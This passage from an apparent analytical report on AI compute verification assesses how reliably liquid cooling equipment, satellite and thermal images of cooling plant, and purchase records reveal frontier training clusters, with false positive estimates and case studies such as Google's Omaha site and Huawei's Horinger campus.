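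Spending on liquid cooling mostly reflects what the largest buyers do. Dell'Oro says the biggest cloud companies account for a substantial share of revenue, and that much of the rest comes from rented data centers, often ones their owners built for AI. The surveys mostly reflect the many small buyers, so an analyst who wants a false positive rate should start from them and use the sales figures to judge which sites buy in bulk.

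### Supercomputers, ordinary cloud servers and cryptocurrency mines

Supercomputers had cold plates before AI racks did. Rahkonen describes supercomputers as similar to AI training clusters, with powerful processors, fast links and dense racks, and lists engineering, scientific research and finance among the uses of supercomputers. When the institute asked operators in 2026 what drives their densest racks, 27% named high-performance computing, the industry's term for supercomputer work, and 21% named training generative AI models. Donnellan and colleagues report that those two uses lead among racks above 50 kilowatts.

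Most recent supercomputers contain accelerators, so an analyst who infers accelerators from their liquid cooling will usually be right about the hardware and mistaken only about its purpose. Japan's Fugaku is an exception. It draws around 30 megawatts and has water-cooled chips, but they are general-purpose processors. Few scientific machines are that large, and governments usually announce the ones that are.

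Some cloud companies cool ordinary servers with liquid. The usual example is OVHcloud, a French company that has water-cooled its own servers for about two decades to save electricity. Liquid cooling on its racks would wrongly suggest that they hold accelerators, as well as that they are used for training. But most operators haven't followed OVHcloud. In a 2025 survey, 69% of operators chose higher rack density as a driver of adoption, making it the most common answer. Only 22% chose environmental sustainability, the lowest share since the question first appeared in 2021.

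Cryptocurrency miners use immersion tanks for dense installations, and in February 2025 Rahkonen wrote that AI operators had not yet adopted them, so a tank order is mild evidence against a frontier cluster. The tanks are easy to recognize because they are roughly 3 meters long and 1.5 meters wide and high. An order for CDUs alone is harder to interpret, because tanks with a coolant that stays liquid also need a CDU, built in or beside them. A purchase of cold plates, or of a large amount of non-conducting fluid, would show which kind of system the buyer has.

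### Companies with a few dense racks

According to Rahkonen, businesses that train their own models typically use hundreds to a few thousand GPUs, with less power per rack than the large AI companies. A company with 1,000 GPUs in GB200 racks would have 14 racks, and coolant would remove about 1.6 megawatts of their heat. Two of CoolIT's largest CDUs could handle that, while the list for a 100-megawatt site has 68 to 168 CDUs.

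Business software without any AI also raises rack density. In the institute's 2026 survey, 59% of operators said that applications such as databases drove their densest racks, almost three times the share that named AI training. These racks mostly stay below 50 kilowatts, so air can cool them. But most operators in the 2025 cooling survey thought liquid cooling became necessary somewhere above 20 kilowatts per rack, well below Rahkonen's ceiling, so some will buy it for racks that good air cooling could have handled.

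Other operators are holding back from liquid cooling. When asked for the biggest barriers, 39% of respondents chose the lack of standards across systems and 38% chose cost. Uptime Institute says most operators are reluctant to commit to dense racks until others have proven the results, and it expects those that publicize huge liquid-cooled clusters to remain a minority. Business systems also tend to run cooler than AI hardware. The title of Davis (2025), *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*, makes the same distinction.

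The size of a single CDU is a weaker clue to its buyer than it once was. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that recent installations have moved towards units of hundreds of kilowatts or several megawatts, often with spares, to serve whole rows of racks. A bank with one row of AI servers might now choose a model that only large cloud companies would have wanted a few years ago, though the number of units still distinguishes the two.

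### Sites that serve models to users

Inference sites are the hardest to tell from training clusters, because running a very large model requires much of the same hardware as training it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight holds 640 gigabytes, less than a third of the model. The operator needs at least 25 GPUs to store the parameters, and more to keep track of users' conversations.

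The model produces its answer in pieces about the length of a short word. For each piece, the GPUs that share the model have to exchange partial results, and a slow link delays them all. The copper links inside a GB200 NVL72 therefore help with inference for the same reason they help with training.

Training and inference place different demands on the network between racks. For inference, a company can send different users' requests to different racks, which then exchange little data. Training one model on the whole site requires fast links between all the racks. An inspector could look for that difference in the network equipment, but it doesn't affect the cooling.

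DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, may soon provide an example. It is building a data center in Inner Mongolia and plans to equip it with 160,000 or more of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, TechNode reports, citing Bloomberg. People familiar with the plan say the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek currently has no plans to train models on them. The whole site is meant to reach gigawatt scale, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips.

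Epoch AI expects the same family of chips at Horinger to draw about 1.8 kilowatts each, including the other equipment in the halls. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 would draw about 290 megawatts, twice as much as 100,000 H100s with their networking and storage. TechNode doesn't mention the cooling, and Huawei offers both air-cooled and liquid-cooled systems for this generation. If DeepSeek chose the liquid-cooled SuperPoD, it would need about 20. An analyst looking at the cooling equipment would see a very large site full of linked accelerators and might reasonably conclude it was a frontier training cluster.

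The reported purpose could also change. Huawei presented the 950DT in 2025 as a chip for training as well as inference, so DeepSeek could later train models on the same machines without buying new cooling equipment.

Smaller inference sites can still choose between air and liquid cooling. Tom's Hardware's *China’s AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* reports that air cooling is increasingly limited to low-density inference, where analysts expect liquid cooling to spread more slowly than in training clusters. But in 2026, operators cited inference as often as training as the reason for their densest racks, at 21% each. Donnellan and colleagues note that inference had never matched training before.

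### Efficiency limits in China

Chinese energy policy gives data center operators a reason unrelated to AI to buy liquid cooling. The government sets targets for power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling, electrical losses and other overhead use a quarter as much power as the IT equipment. The closer the target is to 1, the less power an operator can use for chillers and fans.

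Liquid cooling can raise a site's PUE even as it cuts total power, because the fans inside servers count as IT power. Suppose an air-cooled site draws 100 megawatts of IT power, including 10 for server fans, and another 30 for its cooling plant and other overhead, giving a PUE of 1.30. If cold plates replaced all the fans and overhead stayed the same, total power would fall from 130 to 120 megawatts, but PUE would rise to 120 ÷ 90, or 1.33. With warmer water, though, the operator can run the chillers less. If that cut overhead to 20 megawatts, PUE would fall to 1.22 and the site would meet a target of 1.25.

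A PUE target therefore encourages operators to use warm-water liquid cooling, whether they train models or store photographs, but doesn't require it. Donnellan and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.52 worldwide, but 23% of respondents worked in data centers below 1.3. New sites in suitable climates often reach that level with outside air or evaporative cooling. Parts of western China, where the government wants more data centers, are cold and dry enough for operators to try the same.

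China also has many AI clusters that are too small for frontier training. According to Tom's Hardware, the country's industry ministry counted 42 clusters of about 10,000 accelerators, each around a tenth the size of Colossus 1 when it started. Companies building new sites in western China can plan for liquid cooling from the outset, so a fair number of these clusters may use it.

The surveys don't help much in measuring this, because only 2% of respondents to the 2025 cooling survey and 9% of respondents to the 2026 general survey were in China. The false positive rate there is probably higher than the surveys suggest, and China is where foreign analysts most want to use the indicator.

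### An estimate of the false positive rate

The rate depends on whether the indicator is any liquid cooling equipment, even for a single row, or liquid cooling for most of a site's racks. The estimate below calculates both rates for a hypothetical 1,000 sites above 10 megawatts, excluding frontier training clusters.

*Compute at Scale* estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size in 2023, and that only a small fraction hosted considerable AI clusters. Companies have built many more since, so 1,000 is a plausible round number. The table includes about as many cryptocurrency mines as the Energy Information Administration counted in the United States, and about as many other AI sites as Epoch AI lists in its directory. The figure of 20 supercomputers is a guess.

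| Type of site | Sites | Any liquid cooling | Liquid for most racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud, rented and enterprise sites | 750 | 25% (188) | 3% (23) |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 130 | 5% (7) | 0% (0) |
| AI sites that don't train frontier models | 100 | 55% (55) | 55% (55) |
| Scientific supercomputers | 20 | 90% (18) | 90% (18) |
| All | 1,000 | 27% (268) | 10% (96) |

The 25% for ordinary sites is between the Uptime Institute's 22% and AFCOM's 36%. The 3% is the share of facilities with typical racks of 50 kilowatts or more, and is probably a little high because the survey includes some AI sites. The 55% is TrendForce's forecast for AI chips, rounded up. The figures for mines and supercomputers are based on judgement.

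The rate for any liquid cooling depends more on the figure used for ordinary sites. It falls to 22% with the institute's lower figure of 18% and rises to 35% with AFCOM's 36%. The rate for sites that mostly use liquid depends more on the AI sites. It would be 7% if only a third of them mostly used liquid, in line with TrendForce's figure for 2025, and 14% if all of them did. Reasonable ranges are therefore 20 to 35% for any liquid cooling and 7 to 14% for liquid in most racks.

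An analyst can also ask only whether a site holds accelerators. AI sites and most supercomputers then count as true cases, and about 3% of the remaining sites would still be mistaken for them because they use liquid cooling in most racks. If the analyst already knows that a site holds accelerators and wants to know whether it trains frontier models, the comparison is with the 100 other AI sites. Of these, 55% use liquid cooling in most racks, and that share is rising.

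These figures cover only rack-side liquid equipment. Air-cooled chillers were the most common way of releasing heat outdoors in the institute's 2025 survey, where 35% of facilities used them as their main method. Large AI sites buy them too.

### Whether the indicator is losing force

Most of the growth in liquid cooling comes from AI. TrendForce attributes it to the newest chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Google, and expects shipments of NVIDIA's liquid-cooled racks to double in 2026. Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports that sales of cooling equipment grew by nearly 50% in the year to the first quarter, as operators installed liquid cooling for AI. Over roughly the same period, the typical rack outside the densest facilities gained only 0.3 kilowatts. A large order of liquid cooling equipment is about as good a sign that a site holds accelerators as it was two years ago.

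Small orders may become less useful for identifying training clusters. In the year to spring 2026, 52% of facilities in the institute's survey built or upgraded space for high-density racks, and 70% planned to in the following year. If every AFCOM respondent who plans to adopt liquid cooling does so, 64% of ordinary sites would have some of it, and the table's rate for any liquid cooling would double to 56%. That is an upper limit, since the institute expects some organizations to drop or postpone their plans, but a single CDU order would still be much weaker evidence about a site than it is now.

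The share of sites with liquid cooling in most racks will rise too, even if no ordinary data center changes its cooling. As liquid-only racks replace older chips, the share among the 100 AI sites in the table will rise from 55% towards 100%, which would raise the overall share from 10% to about 14%.

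## What satellite images of cooling plant show

The percentages above describe indoor equipment that an outside observer can't see, but anyone can buy a satellite image of the outdoor cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) claims that this plant makes large sites discoverable and allows estimates of their capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Both claims are about how much heat a site can release. Whether that heat comes from accelerators or web servers is a separate question that researchers have tested far less.

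### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI prefers images with pixels no wider than 30 centimeters, because it counts individual fans. A cooling tower's fans can be several meters across and fill many pixels. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are much smaller. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they generally show up clearly only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimeters.

The analyst first decides what kind of machine is in the picture. Air-cooled chillers look like boxes with a grid of small fans on top, and cooling towers look like blocks with a few large fans. At Abilene, Epoch AI saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and concluded they were air-cooled chillers. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint.

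The next step uses a regression, which is a formula fitted to known cases so that it predicts one quantity from others. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features predict a unit's capacity well. For air-cooled chillers the formula uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a formula of their own. The predicted capacity of one unit then goes into

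IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because a site must also remove heat from its power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI calculates the power of the whole facility by multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE, which is the facility's PUE at full capacity. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence about the particular site.

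### The towers at Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Its image shows a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. For comparison, it cites a permit that lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. An industry convention allows 3 gallons per minute for each "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat, so

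144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but they don't describe the seven towers in the picture. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute, for a total of 144,480. The seven towers of one building would handle half of that flow, or about 106 megawatts of heat.

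So either the formula overstated the capacity of one building by a factor of two, or the 210.5 megawatts covers both buildings and the caption left out the second. Other evidence favors the second explanation. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, or 158 for the pair. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the pair would draw about 190 megawatts, and the towers' rated capacity would be about 10% more than that. A single building with 210.5 megawatts of cooling would have 2.7 times as much as its computers need.

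NDEE lists 81 large diesel engines for backup generators on the same permit. Together they burn fuel at a rate of about 590 megawatts. If they turn 38% of that into electricity, which is normal for engines of this size, they supply about 220 megawatts. That is enough for two buildings with 79 megawatts of IT power each, but far too little if each building needed 210 megawatts of cooling.

The close match also depends on the convention that water cools by about 5.6 K in the tower. A permit gives the water flow, and the heat that flow carries depends on how much the water cools. If the water cooled by 8 K, the same flow would carry 305 megawatts. The match is good evidence that the tower formula is sensible, but it doesn't check the formula against measured heat.

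The permit doesn't show what the buildings are for either. It lists the operator as Westwood Solutions LLC, and NDEE describes the site as an "electronic data center", with a standard explanation that such places store, process and serve data. An analyst with only the permit and the image would know how much heat the site can release but would have no sign of TPUs.

### How far off the estimates are

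Epoch AI reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, this means the true value would be between 71 and 140 megawatts about 80% of the time.

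The 1.4 figure is the better one to use. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the reference values and says the largest error was higher before tuning. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than it fits a new site.

Based on manufacturers' specifications, the model's errors could be much larger, because the same machine can have half or twice the capacity the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. An earlier version of Epoch AI's explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, attributes this to fan speed. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

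Spare chillers are another source of error because satellite images don't show which chillers are on standby. Vertiv's design for GB200 racks has eight 1,481-kilowatt chillers for 6.9 megawatts of IT power. An analyst who counted all eight and divided their total capacity by an overhead of 1.2 would estimate 9.9 megawatts, about 43% too high. Other owners buy fewer spares, so the analyst can't correct for them without knowing the design.

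The worst published error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the machines outside for cooling towers, and the tower formula gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. It later learned that they were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils of hot refrigerant without evaporating any water. Evaporating water lets a fan remove much more heat than blowing air over a dry coil does, so the tower formula greatly overstates the heat a dry machine can remove.

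Epoch AI had reason for doubt because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error, such as 50%, would have passed that check. Warm-water racks will make such errors more likely, because dry coolers, chillers with free cooling and condensers all look like boxes with fans from above but remove different amounts of heat per fan.

Epoch AI compares several estimates for important sites. It has six for Abilene, from sources that include direct reports of power, the cooling model and the number of chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

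### Colossus, and the doubts of Heim and Pilz

The Federation of American Scientists examined xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. It reports that Epoch AI calculated a capacity of about 200 to 500 megawatts from this cooling equipment, in line with the expected 300 megawatts.

This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The upper figure is two and a half times the lower one, so the range would also have included an expected 220 or 480 megawatts. The study's author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database and took the calculation from there, so the study doesn't provide an independent estimate. The 300 megawatts is also an imprecise benchmark, because it is the grid power that xAI requested from the local utility, and the site also has gas turbines.

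Electrical equipment allowed a better estimate at the same site. The utility had published a map showing that a planned substation would supply 150 megawatts. The study identified a third substation of roughly the same size in a later image and inferred that it would supply another 150. The utility's announcement gave 150 megawatts for the new substation and 142 for the older one. The method worked because the utility had published a figure for a neighboring substation. Such figures are often missing in countries that disclose little.

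According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts can hardly determine from them the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

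The reply is mostly right about power. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 can separate a 100-megawatt site from a gigawatt one, though it gives the plant's capacity, not the power in use on a given day. Heim and Pilz's objection about the number and type of chips still stands. Epoch AI usually infers chips from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming companies install chips about three months after buying them. For example, it assigns a mix of TPU v6e and v7 to a Google building that opens in early 2026, and NVIDIA's B200 to a Microsoft building from spring 2025. The opening date and the power come from the image, and everything else comes from sales data.

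Estimates for Google's buildings in Omaha and in Council Bluffs, just across the river in Iowa, depend heavily on which chips the buildings are assumed to hold. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) describes the same kind of building, with seven cooling towers and 79 megawatts of IT power. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for both sites.

| Building | Running since | IT power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
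|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| Council Bluffs 1 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 68,000 |
| Council Bluffs 2 | June 2025 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| Council Bluffs 3 | July 2026 | 79 MW | 160,000 |
| Omaha 5 (planned) | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The estimates of computing capacity differ by a factor of ten, although the power is the same in every row. Omaha 2 and Council Bluffs 1 have the same start date, yet their estimates differ by 40%. Epoch AI updated the two entries a month apart and may have changed its view of Google's chips in between. Someone who knows the cooling plant perfectly but nothing about the chips could be wrong about computing capacity by much more than the cooling model's error.

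Images can also show whether the plant is running. In January 2026, water vapor came from five of the seven towers at each of the first two Council Bluffs buildings, and Epoch AI concluded that both buildings were close to full capacity. That conclusion is reasonable if two towers at each building are spares. But vapor is easier to see in cold air, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that images don't show fan speed, so the five towers could be running well below their limit.

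### Horinger's three zones

Huawei's Horinger campus is one of the few published cases in which an analyst has used outdoor cooling equipment to tell AI buildings from others. Huawei began clearing land for West, North and South Zones in October 2023. Epoch AI counts the West and South Zones as AI data centers because they later had "the cooling capacity indicative of AI workloads", and excludes the North Zone because it lacked that capacity.

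Schneider Electric's GB200 hall has about nine times as much IT power per square meter of floor as its ordinary hall, so a building full of dense racks needs far more cooling plant than an ordinary building of the same size. The useful measure is therefore cooling capacity divided by floor area, because a small AI building and a large ordinary one can have similar total capacity.

Epoch AI gives no threshold for either quantity, however, and the evidence from outside the images is uneven. It is fairly good for the South Zone. Epoch AI cites a report that the zone's Building 6 can support 100,000 AI accelerator cards and will receive Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. That building was still under construction in August 2026, so the report is better evidence of the zone's purpose than of what is in Buildings 4 and 5, which are already running.

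For the West Zone, Epoch AI cites a local government notice that Building 2 had passed a completion filing in September 2026. It also multiplies the planned number of chips by a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding Horinger New Area. The notice is evidence of when the building will open, but neither it nor the occupancy rate is evidence of what the building will hold. Epoch AI lists company disclosures among its sources for the campus as a whole, so the presence of Ascend chips somewhere on the site is not in doubt.

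Epoch AI cites no evidence about the North Zone apart from the cooling. The zone may well hold Huawei's ordinary cloud servers. It could also be waiting for equipment, or hold Ascend servers in racks of modest power, cooled with outside air as at Amazon's site in Indiana. Inner Mongolia is cold enough for that during much of the year. The label is therefore plausible, but nobody outside Huawei seems to have confirmed it.

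Even a confirmed label would provide little information about ordinary buildings with dense cooling. A scientific supercomputer would pass a test based on cooling per square meter, and a cryptocurrency mine might too. An ordinary five-story data center could look as dense from above as a one-story AI hall, because the cooling plant for all five floors surrounds a single building. Dividing by floor area instead of roof area fixes this, but only if the analyst can work out the number of floors, perhaps from shadows.

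### Why a list of AI sites gives no false positive rate

Epoch AI's database is the largest public collection of such images, but it can't show how well cooling plant identifies AI sites because it lists only sites that run AI hardware. Epoch AI also finds its candidates in company announcements, news, other databases and social media, so by the time somebody examines the cooling at a site, there is usually already a report that it has accelerators.

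Epoch AI's list of AI data centers can give a sensitivity, at least for sites that attract attention. Estimating a false positive rate requires checking ordinary data centers too, which Epoch AI hasn't done. The chip model makes this gap worse because it infers chips from ownership and date, so it would assign TPUs to an ordinary Google data center that got onto the list by mistake.

The researchers sometimes find sites by eye. While looking for one of Meta's sites near New Albany, Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In Madison County, Mississippi, where press reports had placed some Amazon data centers, they spotted newly cleared land and large buildings that they recognized because they resembled a building they knew in Indiana. But Amazon's AI buildings share their design with its older cloud buildings, so the resemblance identified Amazon as the owner but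 didn't show what the servers inside were used for.

A proper test would be inexpensive by the standards of this field. Researchers could mix images of large data centers known to run ordinary workloads with images of AI sites of similar power, and ask analysts to sort them blind. If the analysts made no mistakes on 30 ordinary sites, the false positive rate would probably be below 10%. Horinger's North Zone, even if confirmed, would be only one such site, and one correct answer is compatible with almost any false positive rate.

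Without such a test, the best guide is what people who work on verification expect. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images as a highly feasible way to detect data centers under construction, but think the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. They say analysts may even struggle to tell a data center from another industrial building.

### Finding data centers among other buildings

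Joshua Clymer's program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use this result to argue that satellites can find hidden facilities. As they describe it, the program tells data centers from other buildings but doesn't do the harder task of separating AI sites from other data centers, so finding a large cloud campus with no accelerators would count as a success.

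The program missed four sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. A note in the data describes the smallest as a small university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false positive rate for the program, which matters because a program that labeled every building a data center would also find all the sites above 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis.

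In a real search, even a low false positive rate would leave analysts with many buildings to rule out. Suppose a government scanned a million large buildings, including 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts, and its program found all the data centers but also flagged 1% of the other buildings. Analysts would have to check about 10,000 warehouses, factories and hospitals to find the 1,000 data centers, and by the estimate in the section above, roughly 750 of those data centers would be ordinary ones.

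The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about such searches. It considers images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize, and it describes automated detection as mostly conceptual for now. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Clymer's result supports only the ability to recognize a data center in an image already centered on one, which is much easier than searching a whole country.

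Koopmanschap and Barten also work out how the outdoor evidence fades as a site shrinks. They assume that nobody is trying to hide it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical outdoor plant | How common the plant is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers on 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², and on 3% of others |
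| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

The telltale sign of a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is a cooling plant that is unusually large for its building. The computers would fit into about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have an array of cooling towers. The mismatch could also help a little in distinguishing AI clusters from ordinary data centers. At the 1.6 kilowatts per square meter of Schneider Electric's older design, 2,000 square meters of ordinary racks would release only about 3 megawatts of heat, so 10 megawatts of cooling on a building that size suggests dense racks, if it has only one floor.

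Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. This limit is more stable when measured in megawatts than in H100-equivalents. Ten thousand H100s with their networking and storage draw about 14.5 megawatts, but the same computing capacity in GB200 racks needs only about 8, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked. Each new generation of chips therefore lets an owner fit more computing into a site that satellites may miss.

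Koopmanschap and Barten think that if an owner tries to hide a site, nobody can rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger size to be difficult to conceal. They base their upper bound on the number of chips that investigators can't trace to an owner, which they put at around a million.

### Buildings with no fans to count

Epoch AI says its cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside. This is a big exception because it includes the early buildings at New Carlisle. An analyst who applied the reasoning from Horinger to those buildings would put them in the same class as the North Zone.

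For such a site, the analyst has to rely on other signs of power use. Backup generators and substations are still visible, and US permits for diesel engines often list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity can also mislead, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power than they use.

Photographs from aircraft might show some of what satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten note that drones and planes can photograph a site from the side and resolve details of a few centimeters, which could reveal the air intakes and exhausts in the walls of Amazon's buildings. They add that a state can close its airspace, so this method is hardest to use against the owners most likely to run a large hidden site. Epoch AI already uses drone video at some sites to identify the exact type of cooling equipment.

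According to the Federation of American Scientists, a photograph taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of racks the builders are planning. Dividing the site's power by the number of rows would give a rough figure for power per row, which would hint at rack density without relying on the cooling equipment.

### What thermal images add

A thermal infrared sensor records how warm surfaces are, so it can show heat leaving a building even if there are no fans outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart expect infrared imaging to show which data centers are in use, and suggest that an unusually steady temperature through the day could be a sign that chips are running constantly.

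Commercial thermal images have become sharper. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists gives its resolution as up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, one of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans would be less than two pixels wide, and a chiller's fans would blur together. Thermal images therefore can't replace optical ones for counting fans, but they can show which building, or part of a building, is hot.

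SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its thermal images can prove to investors that a site has begun operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and show when only one building on a campus is drawing power. That would improve on the methods used at Horinger, where Epoch AI used water vapor, parked cars and colored smears on the fans to judge whether buildings were running. The smears appear because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, while the blades are spinning. SatVu is selling this service, and its claim that the service works in any weather is too strong because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

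Heat alone doesn't show that a site is used for AI. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that was giving off a lot of heat. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to use the same kind of images to watch blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares. An ordinary cloud campus would look much like an AI site that uses the same amount of power. The temperature of the cooling plant is also an unreliable guide to how much power a site uses. Cooling towers shed most of their heat by evaporating water, so their exhaust can be cooler than that of a dry cooler releasing the same amount of heat.

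Thermal images would be most useful at sites like Amazon's, where there is no cooling plant to count. A building that releases 57 megawatts of heat in exhaust air 15 K warmer than its intake air should stand out from a neighboring warehouse, but no one seems to have published such a comparison for an AI site.

Repeated thermal images might one day help tell training from serving, because demand for chatbots rises and falls with the working day, while a training run uses its chips around the clock. SatVu says that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, often enough to detect a large daily rhythm. But an operator with spare chips at night has a strong incentive to fill them with other work, and the mass of a building and its water would smooth out the remaining swings. A steady temperature would therefore fit a training run, a well-used inference site or a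 Bitcoin mine.

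## What purchase records reveal

Coolant distribution units (CDUs) and their pipework stand indoors, where satellites can't see them, but buying them leaves several kinds of record. Suppliers announce large deals, report to their investors and keep order books. Builders apply for permits, and public bodies invite bids. To tie a purchase to a cluster, an analyst needs to know the site, the type of equipment, its capacity and the delivery date. Public records seldom include all four for the same purchase.

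### Announcements and company filings

In November 2025, Schneider Electric (2025) announced what it called the largest data center cooling project in North America, a $1.9 billion supply agreement with Switch, which rents out data center space. The agreement covers chillers, prefabricated power modules and three years of chiller maintenance. Deliveries run across 2025 and 2026, according to TechInformed's *Schneider Electric signs $2.27 billion U.S. data center supply deals*. Schneider Electric does not give the number of chillers, the capacity in megawatts or the site. Switch has five campuses, in Las Vegas, Tahoe Reno, Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Austin.

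The agreement's price gives a rough idea of how much capacity it serves. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power to build, including land and utility works but not computers. At that rate, $1.9 billion would build a complete site of about 160 megawatts. Chillers and power modules are only part of a site's cost, so the agreement probably serves considerably more capacity than that. If all the equipment went to one campus, the site could hold well over 76,000 GPUs in GB200 racks. If Switch divided it among five campuses, each share might serve ordinary customers. Switch describes itself as a provider of AI, cloud and enterprise data centers, and chillers suit all three.

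Smaller suppliers sometimes publish much more. Data Center Frontier's *Building the Thermal Backbone of AI* describes an agreement between DarkNX, which is developing a 300-megawatt AI campus in Ontario, Canada, and Accelsius, which makes "two-phase" cold plates, in which coolant boils as it absorbs heat from the chip. The first two buildings, at 65 megawatts each, are due to receive the equipment in 2026 and 2027, along with chillers from Johnson Controls. The article omits only the campus's exact location and the future user of the chips.

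The same article reports that LG Electronics won a contract to supply cooling for a hyperscale data center under construction in North America. It does not give the buyer, capacity, date or a more specific location.

A detailed purchase record can also point to a site that isn't a frontier training cluster. NJFX, which runs a landing station for undersea cables in New Jersey, has finished the basic design for a hall with chillers, CDUs and a fan wall. The hall will draw 10 megawatts, with 8 available to the computers. That would power about 3,800 GPUs in GB200 racks, far too few for a frontier training cluster. Data Center Frontier expects the hall to run trained models for users.

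The table compares these records with two others, Vertiv's order book and the permit for Google's Omaha site.

| Record | Site | Equipment | Capacity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric and Switch | One or more of five campuses | Chillers, power modules | Dollars only | 2025–2026 |
| DarkNX and Accelsius | Province only | Two-phase cold plates, chillers | 300 MW | 2026 and 2027 for the first phase |
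| LG's North American contract | Continent only | "Cooling solutions" | None | None |
| NJFX's hall | Yes | Chillers, CDUs, fan wall | 10 MW | None |
| Vertiv's order book | None | One total for all products | Dollars only | Mostly within 12–18 months |
| Omaha air permit | Yes | Cooling towers | Water flow | None |

Company filings are more reliable than press releases, but they combine thousands of orders. According to Vertiv's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its backlog of accepted but undelivered orders was $15.0 billion at the end of 2025, up from $7.2 billion a year earlier. That total includes power equipment, racks and services as well as cooling. About 85% of Vertiv's sales are for data centers, and the rest are for telephone networks and factories.

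A secret site would be hard to notice in Vertiv's order backlog, which more than doubled in a year. By Epoch AI's figure, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $1.2 billion to build. Even if Vertiv supplied all of it, the order would be 8% of the backlog, and cooling equipment alone would be a smaller share.

Filings also provide order data less often than before. In February 2026, Vertiv said it would stop publishing its orders and backlog every quarter, according to Data Center Frontier's *Vertiv’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2026). Its orders had just risen about 252% from the same quarter a year earlier, excluding acquisitions and currency effects. Management called orders "lumpy" and said quarterly figures cause too much volatility, according to the earnings call transcript on TickerTrends. Vertiv will still publish its backlog annually. It also still mentions growth when it is good, and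 in October it reported that third-quarter orders had grown more than 100% (Vertiv, 2026).

### Permits and public tenders

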